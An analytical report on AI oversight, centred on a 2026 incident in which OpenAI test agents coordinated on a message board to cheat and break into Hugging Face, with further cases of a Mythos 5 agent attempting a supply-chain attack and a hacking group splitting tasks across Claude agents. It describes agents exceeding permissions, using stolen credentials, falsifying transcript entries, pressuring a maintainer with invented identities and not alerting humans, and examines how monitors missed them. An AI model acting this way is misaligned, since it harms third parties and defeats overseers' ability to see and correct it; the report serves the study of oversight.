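The agents developed customs with names like HOLD, VETO and STOP, which they used mostly to manage shared tools and to avoid undoing one another's work, although the customs look like a system of peer checks. In one case, an agent stopped responding while it had sole charge of a shared file. The file was part of a plan to cheat, but a teammate handled the problem sensibly. It announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and replaced the file when none came. The first agent later thanked it.

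Another agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None replied, so it went ahead. Their silence was hardly evidence that any of them had read the proposal. The payment company should treat silence as a refusal whenever an action is hard to reverse.

One veto did stop an agent from emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access. The agent had gained access to an email account but worried that the request would be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. It complied when another agent vetoed the email. Meanwhile, the group continued to break into a company, and Wijk and colleagues think the agent that objected to the email probably took part in that attack. This kind of review covers only the actions that an agent doubts enough to submit.

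Asking peers could also lead an agent to drop a justified doubt. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent, which had no more right to authorise the action than the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

The agents began to sign their messages after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not that the sender had the right to give orders. Somebody outside the group would have had to decide who had that right.

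### Refusals and reports

A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found one that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. OpenAI quotes two more, one of which called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." It also reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Neither account gives the total number of refusals, though Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did.

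No agent is known to have alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for attempts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one reasoned, "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way. A few instead posted their concerns on the message board where the attackers were organising, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

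An agent that leaves protects others only if someone learns why it left. The payment company could give every agent a simple way to report to a person or a supervisor, and tell it that reporting is part of its task. The incident doesn't show how many agents would use such a channel, because these agents didn't have one.

### What ended the attack

Objections from within the group did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process shut them down, but don't know which or why. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. It could see the intrusion for itself and revoke access without reading any agent's reasoning.

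OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack, although its staff had seen several warning signs. The table draws on both OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of the board |
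| 27 June | An alert that led responders to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic had crashed the package store, and an intruder had administrator access | Staff took the store offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to the package store | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

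Between the last alert and the first shutdowns, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and worked out that the two incidents were connected.

In terms of the four jobs of oversight, OpenAI saw some of what was happening by late May but didn't judge it correctly or stop it. Under new rules that address this gap, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds.

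### What the case cannot show

The incident did not test a supervisor model, because OpenAI did not run its existing monitors, which read agents' reasoning, on these evaluations. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that, in preliminary tests, a separate reviewer model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it was given. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rates. Wijk and colleagues couldn't check them because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The alert of 27 June also shows that staff can receive a warning and still let a run continue.

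The case isn't a fair test of peer checks either. Nobody had asked these agents to review each other, and their tasks gave many of them a reason to cheat. About 95 per cent ran a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. A group with models from several developers might or might not have included more agents that refused. The incident does show that agents in a large group can recognise that they are breaking the rules and still not stop each other or tell anyone.

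### The audit afterwards

The investigation was a form of central oversight, though it came too late to prevent anything. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. This was too much for people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate that the computing, which OpenAI supplied free, was worth about $400,000.

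That is roughly $300 per transcript. If the payment company's hundred agents each produced one such transcript a day, auditing them all as thoroughly would cost about $30,000 a day. The company's transcripts would probably be much shorter, and the company wouldn't need to search each one for a dozen kinds of misconduct, as the investigators did. Still, an audit this deep is better suited to incidents and random samples than to everyday work.

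The investigators first had about 80 transcripts and then about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that those 285 covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. To test the final set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and found the agent that had written 99 of them. Any company that keeps two separate records of its agents' work could use this method to check whether an auditor has been given everything.

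The larger set changed the findings. The investigators discovered only in their last period on site that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the examples they found were small tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, a supervisor that relies on transcripts needs to get some of its evidence from a system the agents can't reach.

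GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

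Some of the transcripts that GPT-5.6 Sol analysed came from agents running the same model, which had joined in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any. Its summaries were charitable, which might reflect leniency towards models like itself or a habit of accepting whatever account it reads. The tests of single monitors left the same question open. Having a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis would have helped to answer it and to check the findings.

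### A student and a maintainer

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with its own tests. It reports that an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of the 122 runs of a hacking challenge it gave to several models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's statement that the maintainer caught and refused the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a 24-year-old student, Sinan Can Demir, helped by warning the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent then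 used a second account to try to discredit Demir.

Distributed checking worked here. The student and the maintainer were both people outside the test, and the code could not be added without the maintainer's approval. The false identities would have been more dangerous in a project that accepted changes by counting votes, since one agent could have cast several. This is a single success, however, and a project with a busier maintainer and no alert student might have accepted the code.

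According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Most of the delay was therefore in discovering the incident. The paper does not settle how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

### Harm in pieces

The agents in an earlier case did what their operators wanted. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for an espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the group divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the harm while it was spread across those agents.

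As in the earlier example of a harm spread over ten parts of a project, somebody had to look at the pieces together to see their purpose. The company that runs the model has an advantage over any single agent because it can link the tasks to one customer. But it has to examine those tasks together, and a group could remove the advantage by dividing its work among several providers.

Anderson also concludes from the incidents that a monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from another model family. That would have been a sensible precaution at OpenAI, but it would not have helped against GTG-1002 unless the monitor could also see the pieces of the attack together.

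### Outside checks on a developer's monitoring

Developers usually assess their own monitors, and outsiders seldom see the evidence. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, one of the report's three main subjects is misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model works against its developer where it could do great damage. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from this to be low as of July.

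METR assessed that part of the report in its *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

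This is a judgment about evidence, and METR did not measure a miss rate. But it shows why a monitor's owner should not be the only one to choose which results outsiders see. The Gujarat auditors became more honest when the factories no longer chose and paid them, and a developer's monitoring could benefit from a similar separation.

Outsiders could also look for agents that no monitor covers. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the report's topics. The payment company could keep a complete list of where its agents run and have someone outside the monitoring team check the monitor's coverage against it.
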